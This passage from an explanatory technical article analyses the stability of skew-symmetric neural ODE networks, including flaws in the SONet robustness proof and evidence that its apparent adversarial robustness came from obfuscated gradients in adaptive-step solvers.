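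The term −γI adds damping. In the linear equation, it makes every distance shrink in proportion to e^(−γt/2). By t = 10, a distance falls to 61% of its original size with γ = 0.1 and to less than 0.005% with γ = 2. Haber and Ruthotto suggest that a little damping may help against noise in the features but warn that too much would bring back the collapse seen with K₋.

A real layer needs an activation function σ, so the equation becomes dx/dt = σ(Ax + b). The matrix DA then determines how the gap between two nearby solutions changes, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of σ at each coordinate. The eigenvalues of DA are still imaginary or zero, because for positive slopes DA has the same eigenvalues as the skew-symmetric matrix D^(1/2)·A·D^(1/2). But when the slopes differ, DA is generally not skew-symmetric, and the exact cancellation in the distance formula no longer applies.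 In the example above, the features were small enough for tanh to be almost linear, so the motion was close to a pure rotation.

Haber and Ruthotto's stability condition also requires the weights to change slowly from layer to layer. They encourage this with a training penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring weight matrices. Ordinary weight decay would not have the same effect, because it penalises large weights regardless of how abruptly they change.

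The constraint did not appear to reduce accuracy on MNIST. With 16 layers, the skew-symmetric network had a validation error of 1.38%, compared with 1.53% for the standard residual network. However, MNIST is an easy test, and the 0.15-point difference is 15 images out of 10,000.

### Weight matrices that are not square

The combination K − Kᵀ makes sense only for a square matrix. Haber and Ruthotto avoid this restriction by adding a second group of features, z, alongside the first group, y:

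dy/dt = σ(Kz + b)

dz/dt = −σ(Kᵀy + b)

If y has n entries and z has m, K is an n × m matrix. Stacking y and z into one long vector gives a weight matrix with K in the upper right corner, −Kᵀ in the lower left and zeros elsewhere. This large matrix is skew-symmetric for every K. (The two lines match the stacked form exactly when the bias is zero and σ is an odd function such as tanh.)

Without σ and b, the squared length of y grows at the rate 2yᵀKz and that of z falls at the same rate, so the combined length of (y, z) stays constant. If each group is a single number and K = 1, the equations describe a weight on a spring, with y as its position and z as its velocity. The length of y alone then swings between its largest value and zero. A perturbation that starts in y can also move into z and back, so the guarantee covers the two groups together but not each one separately.

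### How a solver can undo the rotation

Everything so far about constant distance concerns the exact solution. Euler's method follows the tangent of the circle for a time h and so always lands outside the circle. For a rotation at speed ω, one step takes (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − hωx₂, x₂ + hωx₁). Squaring and adding these coordinates shows that the step multiplies the length by

√(1 + h²ω²)

The gap between two solutions grows by the same factor because the step is linear. With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, ten steps multiply the gap by 1.05, which accounts for the growth under K₀. With h = 1, ten steps multiply it by 32. The ten larger steps cover ten times as much time, so the next table compares step sizes over the same period, up to t = 10.

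| Step size h | Number of steps | Growth of the gap (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.05 |

Smaller steps reduce the growth but never eliminate it. The speed ω matters as much as the step size because the formula depends only on their product, hω. A network with h = 0.1 and ω = 10 also expands gaps 32-fold in ten steps. The skew-symmetric constraint doesn't limit ω, and training can raise ω by enlarging the weights.

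The usual stability test for Euler's method requires |1 + hλ| to be at most 1 for every eigenvalue λ. A nonzero imaginary eigenvalue always fails this test. *Long Range Propagation on Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024) makes the same observation about a skew-symmetric network for data in which the links between items change over time. The paper's remedy, which Haber and Ruthotto also use, is to subtract a small constant from the diagonal of the weight matrix.

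How much damping this takes depends on the speed of rotation. In Haber and Ruthotto's form the eigenvalues become −γ/2 ± iω, and the test turns into

(1 − hγ/2)² + h²ω² ≤ 1

For ω = 1 and h = 0.1, γ must be about 0.1, which shrinks gaps by only 5% in one unit of time. For ω = 10 and the same step, γ must be 20, which makes the exact equation shrink every gap by a factor of about 22,000 in the same time. If hω exceeds 1, no value of γ satisfies the inequality. Damping therefore suits slow rotations much better than fast ones.

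### Verlet steps

Haber and Ruthotto's other remedy is a better solver. Verlet integration uses the division into y and z and updates the two groups in turn. For the spring example with speed ω, a simple version is

new y = y + hω·z

new z = z − hω·(new y)

Euler's method would use the old y in the second line. With hω = 1 and a start at (1, 0), the Verlet steps visit (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) before returning to (1, 0) on the sixth step. The length is always either 1 or about 1.41, whereas six Euler steps of the same size would multiply the length by 8. Such solvers are called symplectic, which in two dimensions means that each step preserves area.

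Haber and Ruthotto ran two networks with symplectic solvers for 5,000 identical layers, and the features neither exploded nor vanished. The step size still has a limit. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) analyse the linear case in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* and find that some choices of weights make the solution grow at every layer. In the spring example, the steps are stable as long as hω is below 2, but at hω = 3 the length eventually grows almost sevenfold per step.

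*Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning* (Newman, Horesh and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of solver on three-dimensional points labelled by distance from the centre. After 32 layers, the Euler networks had compressed the cloud of points or torn it apart, whereas a leapfrog network (leapfrog is a close relative of Verlet) had kept the cloud's shape and separated the classes. But the leapfrog network also used the skew-symmetric block form, while the Euler networks used an unconstrained weight, so either the solver or the form of the weight could explain the result.

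### Hamiltonian and reversible networks

The block form resembles a Hamiltonian system, which physicists use to describe motion without friction. The motion conserves an energy function H. *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design* (Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues, 2021) shows that several skew-symmetric networks fit one general form, dy/dt = J·∇H(y), where ∇H is the gradient of H and J is a skew-symmetric matrix. If H doesn't depend directly on time, its rate of change is ∇Hᵀ·J·∇H, which is zero for the same reason the distance was constant in the linear case.

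Two trajectories can move apart even when energy is constant along each. For example, if H = p·q, the equations are dq/dt = q and dp/dt = −p. The product p·q never changes along a trajectory, but a difference in q between two trajectories grows like e^t. Galimberti and colleagues also construct a Hamiltonian network whose gradients explode, and they use penalties during training to control this.

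Their main theorem concerns vanishing gradients. They prove that, with a semi-implicit Euler solver (which updates the two groups in turn, as in the Verlet example), the sensitivity of the output to earlier layers can't fall to zero, however deep the network is. This lower bound on sensitivity helps training, but a defence against adversarial perturbations needs an upper bound.

Chang and colleagues found the block form too limited in the functions it could represent. They put two convolutions into each equation and solved the result with Verlet steps:

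new Y = Y + h·K₁ᵀσ(K₁Z + b₁)

new Z = Z − h·K₂ᵀσ(K₂·(new Y) + b₂)

Y and Z each hold half of the image channels. These steps are reversible. Given the new Y and Z, the network can compute the second correction and add it to recover the old Z, then compute the first correction and subtract it to recover the old Y. It can therefore recompute most intermediate states during training instead of storing them.

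This allowed Chang and colleagues to train a 1,202-layer network on a single GPU with 10 GB of memory. It reached 93.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.07% for an ordinary ResNet with the same depth and twice as many parameters. The extreme depth didn't improve accuracy, since their 218-layer version scored 94.02% and a 110-layer ResNet scored 94.26%. By "robust", they mean that their networks cope well with a shortage of training data. When they trained on 3% or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their network was up to 13% more accurate than a ResNet. They didn't test adversarial perturbations.

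### The SONet block

Huang and colleagues took the block form from this work on deep networks and proposed it as a defence. They call their network SONet, for Stabilized neural ODE Network. Each block follows two states, x and z:

dz/dt = σ(W₁x − γz)

dx/dt = σ(W₂z − γx)

The block's input sets x(0), and its output is z(T). The equations are closely related to a residual block. If γ = 0 and z(0) = 0, a single step of size 1 that updates z before x turns x into x + σ(W₂σ(W₁x)), which is a residual block with two layers of weights.

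In a residual block, W₁ and W₂ are trained separately. Huang and colleagues fix W₂ = −W₁ᵀ, which makes the combined weight matrix for x and z skew-symmetric. Without σ and γ, the pair (x, z) would only rotate.

For images, multiplying by W₁ is a convolution, which computes each output value as a weighted sum of a small patch of the input. Multiplying by W₁ᵀ is a transposed convolution, which spreads each value back over the patch it came from. Both operations use the same kernel, so the SONet block needs half as many parameters as a residual block with two convolutions of the same size. For example, with 3 × 3 convolutions from 64 channels to 64 channels, the SONet block has 36,864 weights and the residual block has 73,728.

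The auxiliary state z also allows the input and output to have different sizes. Huang and colleagues use this to turn the final classification layer into an ODE block, in which x holds the image features and z holds one score per class. Every score starts at 1 because the network has no prior information about the label. In the earlier blocks, z starts as a copy of the input, which makes any perturbation √2 times as long in the combined state. Even if each block were a perfect rotation, the bound on the perturbation after five blocks would be about 5.7 times its original size.

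The full SONet is a ten-layer ResNet with the first convolution, all four residual blocks and the final layer replaced by skew-symmetric ODE blocks. Unlike the classifiers described earlier, it has no ordinary convolutional feature extractor before the ODE part and only copies the image channels to widen the network. Huang and colleagues also built SOBlock, a version that needs less computation. It replaces only the first convolution and leaves the rest of the ResNet unconstrained.

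### What the SONet theorem states

Huang and colleagues' stability theorem has three conditions:

- The activation function is strictly increasing, so its slope is positive everywhere. Tanh qualifies, but the common ReLU function, max(0, x), does not because it is flat for negative inputs.
- The damping γ is positive and small.
- The second weight matrix is minus the transpose of the first.

Under these conditions, the theorem states that a block is stable in the sense of Lyapunov for any values of the trained weights. In symbols, for every δ > 0 there is a radius ε > 0 such that

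‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x(0); T) − f(x′(0); T)‖ ≤ δ for all T > 0

where f(x(0); T) is the block's output at time T. The important words are "for all T". Grönwall's inequality also provides a suitable radius for any fixed T, but that radius shrinks exponentially as T grows. Here, one radius works for every integration time, although the theorem doesn't say how large it is.

The proof uses the matrix D(A − γI), where A is the combined skew-symmetric matrix and D again holds the slopes of σ. Because the slopes are positive, this matrix has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)·(A − γI)·D^(1/2). The part that contains A is skew-symmetric, so it adds nothing to the real parts of the eigenvalues, and the damping term −γI makes them all negative. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that the block is stable.

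By default, their experiments use γ = 0 and solve the equations with dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, so the attacked networks don't meet the theorem's damping condition and follow the exact equation only loosely.

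## What does the stability proof leave unproved?

The proof for SONet relies on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian D(A − γI), which describes how a tiny gap between two solutions changes at a given moment. All the eigenvalues have negative real parts, but this guarantees that the gap eventually shrinks only when the equation is linear and its matrix is constant. Even then, the gap can first grow a lot, and an attacker only needs it to be large at time T.

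If the skew-symmetric matrix A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and the activation function has slope 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, then DA has rows (0, −4) and (0.04, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±0.4i. A hand calculation shows that, if the slopes stay the same, the gap moves around an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, so a gap of (0, 1) becomes (−10, 0) after a quarter turn. This still counts as rotation without growth under the eigenvalue test, because the eigenvalues give the speed of the motion but not the shape of its path.

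### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

A better test looks directly at the distance between two solutions. A one-sided Lipschitz constant of an equation dx/dt = f(x) is a number ν for which

(f(x) − f(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≤ ν · ‖x − y‖²

for every pair of states x and y. The left side is the rate of change of half the squared distance between the two solutions. The distance therefore grows at an exponential rate of at most ν, which gives

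‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(νT) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

This resembles Grönwall's bound with ν in place of the ordinary Lipschitz constant L, but ν can be negative. The equations dx/dt = 5x and dx/dt = −5x both have L = 5, but the smallest possible ν is 5 for the first and −5 for the second. If ν is zero or less, the gap between two solutions never grows.

De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, derive ν for the layer σ(Ax + b). By the mean value theorem, the velocities of two solutions differ by DA(x − y), where D holds slopes of σ at points between the two. As in the linear case, only the symmetric part of DA can change the distance, and it does so at a rate no greater than its largest eigenvalue. The slopes depend on the inputs, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst combination:

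ν = max over D of the largest eigenvalue of ½(DA + (DA)ᵀ)

An unconstrained network can have a large ν. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) reports ν ≈ 4.65 for a small MNIST classifier with a 64-dimensional ODE block. With T = 1, the block could stretch the gap between two of its inputs by a factor of up to e^4.65, or about 105. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.7% on clean images to 49.5% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, and to 6.2% at 0.12.

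### Skew-symmetric weights can still separate solutions

Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Structure preserving deep learning* that ν can be positive even with skew-symmetric weights, and that for slopes between 0 and 1 it can be as large as half the largest absolute row sum of A.

This is because, for a skew-symmetric A, the symmetric part has entries ½(dᵢ − dⱼ)aᵢⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the slopes in coordinates i and j. If all slopes are equal, every entry is zero and the distance stays constant to first order. If the slopes differ, the terms no longer cancel, and each entry can reach half the size of aᵢⱼ. No eigenvalue of the symmetric part can exceed its largest absolute row sum.

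The matrix with rows (0, −4) and (4, 0) reaches this limit. With slopes of 1 and 0, both eigenvalues of DA are zero, but its symmetric part has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and −2. So ν = 2, and the bound allows a gap to grow by a factor of up to e², about 7.4, in one unit of time.

The bound is a worst case. To reach it, a solution would have to pass through the worst slopes, and Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) note in *Contractivity of neural ODEs* that there may be no such solution. The gap would also have to keep pointing in the worst direction. Even if the slopes stay at 1 and 0 throughout, the gap turns away from that direction and can grow by a factor of only 4.2 in one unit of time.

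Another hand calculation shows growth of about this size in a complete network. It uses the same A, biases of 1 and −100, and a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. This function is strictly increasing, as the SONet theorem requires. By T = 1, the starting points (0, 0) and (0, −0.1) move to about (2.95, −0.95) and (3.34, −1.05), so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.4. With damping of γ = 0.1, the gap still grows to 0.38.

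Celledoni and colleagues warn that damping may not lower ν. In the two-dimensional example it does, but never to zero. For the damped matrix A − γI and slopes anywhere between 0 and 1, ν = √(γ²/4 + 4) − γ/2. The next table compares the resulting bound with the effect of the same damping in a linear equation, where every slope is 1.

| Damping γ | ν | Bound on growth by T = 1 | Linear equation by T = 1 |
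|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | × 7.4 | × 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | × 7.0 | × 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.24 | × 3.4 | × 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.20 | × 1.2 | × 0.000000002 |

The activation's slope multiplies both the damping and the rotation, so damping has almost no effect in a coordinate where the activation is nearly flat. Tanh has this problem because its slope approaches zero for large inputs. If the slope never fell below 0.1, damping of about 5.7 would be enough to reduce ν to zero in this example.

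Guglielmi and colleagues show how much the minimum slope matters for a 3 × 3 weight matrix that changes over time and is not skew-symmetric. When the slopes stay between 0.5 and 1, their bound on the growth of a gap is 0.87, so every gap shrinks. When the slopes can fall to 0.01, the bound for the same weights rises to 3.48.

### Slopes that change along the way

The slopes in D change with the state, so a small gap v between two solutions follows dv/dt = D(t)Av, whose matrix varies with time. Guglielmi and colleagues stress that, for such an equation, the gap may not shrink to zero even if the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment. Celledoni and colleagues give a similar warning about the eigenvalue analysis of Haber and Ruthotto, on which SONet builds. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, make the corresponding point for nonlinear equations,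 which can be unstable even if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state.

The ellipse from the start of the section shows how this can happen. A quarter turn with slopes of 1 and 0.01 takes the gap from (0, 1) to (−10, 0). If the slopes are then swapped, the ellipse is long in the other direction, and another quarter turn takes the gap to (0, −100). The gap has grown a hundredfold, although the eigenvalues were ±0.4i throughout.

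With damping of γ = 0.1, every eigenvalue has a real part of about −0.05, so the system satisfies the condition in the SONet proof at every moment. The gap still grows about 68-fold over the same period. A network can switch its slopes in this way if its biases change with t.

### The faulty step in SONet's proof

Huang and colleagues go from the negative real parts straight to a statement about length. They conclude that the combined state (x, z) never gets longer:

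‖(x(t), z(t))‖ ≤ ‖(x(0), z(0))‖

This doesn't follow from the eigenvalues, and a counterexample needs only one number in x and one in z. Let the weight be 3 and the activation tanh, so that dx/dt = tanh(−3z) and dz/dt = tanh(3x). The combined matrix has rows (0, −3) and (3, 0). At the state (1, 2), the velocity is (tanh(−6), tanh(3)), or about (−1.000, 0.995). Half the squared length changes at the rate

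1 · (−1.000) + 2 · 0.995 ≈ 0.99

The rate is positive, so the state's norm grows from 2.24 to about 2.77 before shrinking again. The example has no damping, but adding damping of γ = 0.1 only lowers the rate at (1, 2) to about 0.985. Tanh limits the speed in each coordinate to 1, so the state follows a rounded diamond instead of a circle.

A different argument rescues part of the theorem. Suppose that the weights are constant, σ is strictly increasing, and σ(0) = 0. Write x for the whole state, let B = A − γI and u = Bx, and define

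V = Σᵢ ∫ from 0 to uᵢ of σ(s) ds

Each integral is zero when uᵢ = 0 and positive otherwise. Since dx/dt = σ(u), the vector u changes at the rate Bσ(u), and the chain rule gives

dV/dt = σ(u)ᵀ B σ(u) = −γ · ‖σ(u)‖² ≤ 0

The skew-symmetric part contributes nothing, just as in the linear case. V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases along a solution and so confines it. If γ > 0, V is zero only at the equilibrium x = 0. A state that starts close to it therefore stays close, and every state converges to it. For tanh, V is the sum of ln cosh(uᵢ), and its level curves are the rounded diamonds.

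This argument bounds the distance from a state to the equilibrium. An attacker exploits the distance between the states of two different inputs, which can grow even while each state stays on its own diamond.

In the undamped tanh example, suppose z starts as a copy of x, as in SONet's feature blocks. In a linear rotation, all states take the same time to complete a turn. With tanh, a larger diamond-shaped orbit takes longer, because the speed hardly increases with distance from the centre. An input of 1.50 takes about 12.0 units of time per turn, and an input of 1.55 takes about 12.4, so the second state falls further behind with each turn. At T = 180, the two states are on almost opposite sides, and the block's outputs are 1.50 and about −1.75. If the inputs start closer together, the states still separate this way, but later.

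The theorem states that one radius works for every T, but no such radius exists for this block without damping (γ = 0). This case matters because SONet's experiments used γ = 0 by default, though they integrated for far less than 180 units of time.

With γ > 0, the theorem's conclusion does hold for inputs from a bounded set, such as images. All solutions come close to the equilibrium, and so to each other, by some time T* and stay close afterwards. Before T*, the gap between two solutions can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT*), by Grönwall's inequality. But the radius this argument guarantees can be tiny, because the factor can be very large. With L = 3 and T* = 10, it is e³⁰, or about 10¹³.

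### A radius that may be smaller than the attacker's budget

Even a correct proof of Lyapunov stability would not show how large a perturbation the block can tolerate, whereas a robustness test fixes the maximum perturbation size in advance. A block that is stable only for perturbations of length up to 0.000001 still satisfies the definition, but it offers no protection against a visible or nearly visible change.

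The choice of norm makes the required radius larger. The theorem measures distance in ℓ2, while the main CIFAR-10 attacks on SONet have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. That budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Huang and colleagues also tested.

SONet's first step lengthens the perturbation further by copying the three colour channels, along with the attacker's changes, until there are 32 or 64 channels. With 64 channels, the first ODE block receives 65,536 values, each of which may have changed by 0.031. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation can then reach 0.031 × √65,536, or about 7.9. To cover the attack, the theorem would need a radius of at least this size for the first block alone.

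Huang and colleagues mention that the result carries over to other norms up to a constant that depends on the dimension. This constant doesn't affect a Lyapunov statement, which leaves the radius unspecified. But it is 55 for the image and 256 for the copied channels, which can decide whether an attack with a fixed budget succeeds.

Measuring stability in ℓ∞ from the start would avoid the conversion, but skew-symmetric dynamics are poorly suited to this norm. Kuang and Lin study two-dimensional systems whose matrix has eigenvalues α ± βi. They prove that such a system is non-expansive in some weighted ℓ∞ norm only if α is negative and |β| is smaller than |α|, meaning that the damping is stronger than the rotation.

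A skew-symmetric matrix has α = 0, so a pure rotation fails this condition. In the SONet form, a rotation at speed 4 would need γ above 4 to meet it, but the theorem requires only a small positive γ. Kuang and Lin attribute the difference to the symmetries of the norms. Every rotation preserves ℓ2 length, but the only linear maps that preserve ℓ∞ length are those that reorder coordinates and change their signs.

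### Preserved distances and the margin between classes

Even if none of these problems arises and the ODE block preserves every ℓ2 distance exactly, stability alone doesn't widen the margin, because the ratio of a perturbation's size to the distance between the classes stays the same.

For a linear skew-symmetric block, the consequence is easy to work out. Let v be the difference between two classes' weight vectors in the final layer. Leaving out the bias, the lead of one class over the other is

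vᵀ · exp(AT) · x(0) = wᵀx(0), where w = exp(AT)ᵀ · v

Together, the block and the final layer are a linear classifier with weight vector w, which has the same length as v. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. If w has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, this sum is √3072, and an attacker with ε = 0.031 can change the lead by 1.72. Any image with a smaller lead is vulnerable if its pixel values leave room for the change.

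The distance guarantee is exact when the block is linear, but then the block adds nothing to what a linear final layer can do by itself. To separate classes that a linear classifier can't, the block needs a nonlinear activation, and the activation's slope can then differ between coordinates. Some constrained layers keep ν at or below zero even with a nonlinear activation, but SONet's layers don't have that form.

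### Layers outside the theorem

The layers around a stable ODE block can still amplify a perturbation. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues write out the combined bound for a CIFAR-10 network with three ordinary convolutions before the ODE block and a linear layer after it. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the convolutions and A₄ is the final layer, the whole network can stretch a perturbation by at most

‖A₄‖ · e^ν · ‖A₃‖ · ‖A₂‖ · ‖A₁‖

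for T = 1. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A perfectly non-expansive block has ν = 0, which sets only one of the five factors to 1. If each convolution had a norm of 3, the bound would still allow a 27-fold increase before the perturbation reached the block.

De Marinis, Murari and colleagues study networks with a linear layer, an ODE block and another linear layer. They prove that if the linear layers are unrestricted and can be as wide as necessary, these networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, even with a cap on the Lipschitz constant of the ODE block. Some of these functions change abruptly between neighbouring images, so constraining the block alone can't rule out a fragile classifier.

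Limiting the norms of the linear layers as well restricts which functions the network can approximate. For example, a network with an overall Lipschitz constant of at most 5 can't closely approximate f(x) = 10x over a wide range. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between stability and accuracy as inevitable.

SONet avoids part of this problem by using ODE blocks almost throughout, and its average-pooling layer can't increase ℓ2 distances. The theorem covers only the first layer of SOBlock.

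## Why did the robustness of the skew-symmetric network disappear under other attacks?

Huang and colleagues first attacked SONet and SOBlock with PGD. Without any adversarial training, both networks kept more accuracy than a ResNet trained with TRADES. The researchers then attacked the same networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) and with SPSA, which uses no gradients, and most of the robustness disappeared. In the slides for a conference talk on this work, they list the two sets of results as "positive" and "negative" experiments.

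### From PGD to CW and SPSA

Huang and colleagues ran these tests on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. PGD started from the clean image and moved each pixel by 0.003 per step, so it could use the whole budget in eleven steps. CW took up to 100 iterations, and SPSA took 20, with 32 random samples in each. The table gives results for networks with 64 channels. The two ResNets have ten layers and differ in the TRADES constant β.

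| Network and training | Natural (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-1000 (%) | CW (%) | SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock, natural | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| SONet, natural | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| ResNet10, TRADES (β = 6) | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |
| ResNet10, TRADES (β = 1) | 82.74 | 37.64 | 35.78 | 35.78 | 69.97 |

Under PGD-20, SOBlock beat the more robust TRADES network by 17 points, and it was 15 points more accurate on clean images. It also did well against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, scoring 64.70% under PGD-20 and 57.37% under PGD-1000. The better TRADES network scored 58.97% and 58.73%.

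The PGD results already give reason to doubt SONet's robustness. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowers the accuracy of the TRADES network with β = 6 by half a point, but lowers SONet's by 37 points. The extra steps only give the attack more chances to find a harmful perturbation within the same size limit. PGD-20 was therefore far from the worst case for SONet, and PGD-1000 may not have reached it either.

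SOBlock also does better than SONet under PGD-1000, which Huang and colleagues call surprising. SOBlock has a skew-symmetric ODE block only in its first layer, while SONet has them almost throughout. If stable dynamics caused the robustness, more stable blocks should help. A misleading gradient could explain why one block is enough, because every gradient that reaches the pixels must pass through the first layer. But it doesn't explain why PGD fools the full SONet more often.

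The TRADES networks show how strong CW and SPSA normally are. Against the network with β = 6, CW leaves 39.77% accuracy, close to the 44.70% under PGD-1000, while SPSA is much weaker and leaves 65.97%. Against SOBlock, SPSA is far stronger than PGD-1000, leaving 11.68% compared with 55.43%. SPSA uses only the network's outputs and tries 640 random directions, whereas PGD-1000 has access to every weight and computes 1,000 gradients. For SPSA to do so much better, the computed gradients must have been a poor guide to the loss.

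Each attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the tightest bound. These figures are 0% for SOBlock, 11.20% for SONet and 39.77% for the stronger TRADES network. With the narrower 32-channel networks, CW reduced the accuracy of both SONet and SOBlock to 0%, although they had reached 53.67% and 58.21%, respectively, under PGD-20.

The wider SONet's remaining 11% could reflect a little real robustness or the limits of the attacks. Accuracy under CW and SPSA combined may also be lower than under either alone.

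### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

This pattern was familiar from other defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that mislead the attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. They describe three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradients:

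- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the network contains an operation with no useful derivative, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as a network that feeds its output back into itself many times.

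The designers may not intend this. Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so a small change in the pixel either does nothing or flips a digit. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear. Under their own attack, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding in the forward pass but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation, and accuracy fell to 0%.

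They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients. Earlier neural ODE results show some of them:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack has more chances to correct its course, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. SOBlock shows this sign very clearly.
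- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Chu and colleagues came close to this case with their 75% under PGD on MNIST at a budget of 0.5.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, as with Chu and colleagues' flat FGSM results on CIFAR-10. Their PGD accuracy also fell only from 59% to 50% when the budget rose from 8/255 to 20/255.

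A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack wasn't using its information well. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), high white-box accuracy combined with fair black-box accuracy points to a mixture of obfuscated gradients and genuine robustness. SOBlock shows little sign of such a mixture, since its black-box accuracy was low and its accuracy under CW fell to zero.

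A defence that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients, as Athalye and colleagues said when they proposed the list. Other researchers still began to use it as a pass-or-fail test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue against this practice for defences that inject random noise into a network. Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with an attack tailored to it instead.

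An attack tailored to SOBlock could work like the one on thermometer encoding. The attacker would run the adaptive-step solver forwards to get the network's real output, but compute the gradient through a fixed-step solver with the same weights. Huang and colleagues didn't include such an attack in their main experiments. They looked for the cause by changing the solver in the network itself.

### Replacing the solver

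For this experiment, Huang and colleagues used a much larger network, WRN-34-10, which is a ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They trained one SOBlock version with each solver and attacked each trained network with PGD. They did the same with an ODE network (ODENet) without a skew-symmetric constraint.

Euler's method and RK4 used a fixed step of size 1. RK4, a fourth-order method, evaluates f four times per step. The other solvers adjust the step size automatically. Bosh3 and adaptive Heun work like dopri5, but with less accurate formulas.

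| Network | Solver | Tolerance | Natural (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | fixed step | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | RK4 | fixed step | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5 | 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5 | 0.01 | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5 | 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3 | 0.1 | 92.85 | 66.00 | 52.84 |
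| SOBlock | Bosh3 | 0.001 | 92.38 | 65.03 | 55.31 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 92.42 | 61.16 | 55.84 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 92.73 | 57.68 | 45.33 |
| ODENet | Euler | fixed step | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | RK4 | fixed step | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | Dopri5 | 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| ODENet | Dopri5 | 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

PGD makes SOBlock misclassify every image when the network uses a fixed-step solver, but SOBlock keeps between 45% and 63% accuracy under PGD-1000 with an adaptive-step solver. Both versions have skew-symmetric weights, so the weights alone don't protect the network. ODENet, which lacks those weights, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from how adaptive-step solvers choose their steps.

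### How the steps shift during an attack

Huang and colleagues give the standard formula for the error estimate of an adaptive-step solver. It combines the differences between the solver's two results, y and ŷ, in all n entries of the state into one number:

err = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ ((yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / scᵢ)² )

The scale scᵢ is the tolerance plus the tolerance times the size of the entry. For a tolerance of 0.1 and an entry of size 1, it is 0.2. The solver accepts the step if err is at most 1. Whether or not it accepts the step, dopri5 sets the next step size to

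new h = h · 0.9 · (1/err)^(1/5)

The factor 0.9 is a safety margin, and nearby values are also common. By default, a step can't grow more than tenfold or shrink to less than a fifth of its size.

Suppose the state is a single number near 1 and the two estimates differ by 0.05. Then err is 0.25, and the next step is 18.8% longer than the current one. If an attacker changes the input so that the estimates differ by 0.06, err rises to 0.3 and the next step is only 14.5% longer, so the attacker has changed the numerical method as well as the starting point.

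Huang and colleagues recorded the steps that the dopri5 solver took in ODENet during a PGD attack. The block integrates from time 0 to time 1, and the table lists when each step starts and ends.

| Tolerance | After 1 PGD iteration | After 1,000 PGD iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.262, 1 | 0, 0.244, 1 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0.155, 0.827, 1 | 0, 0.149, 0.789, 1 |
| 0.001 | 0, 0.097, 0.423, 1 | 0, 0.094, 0.409, 0.981, 1 |

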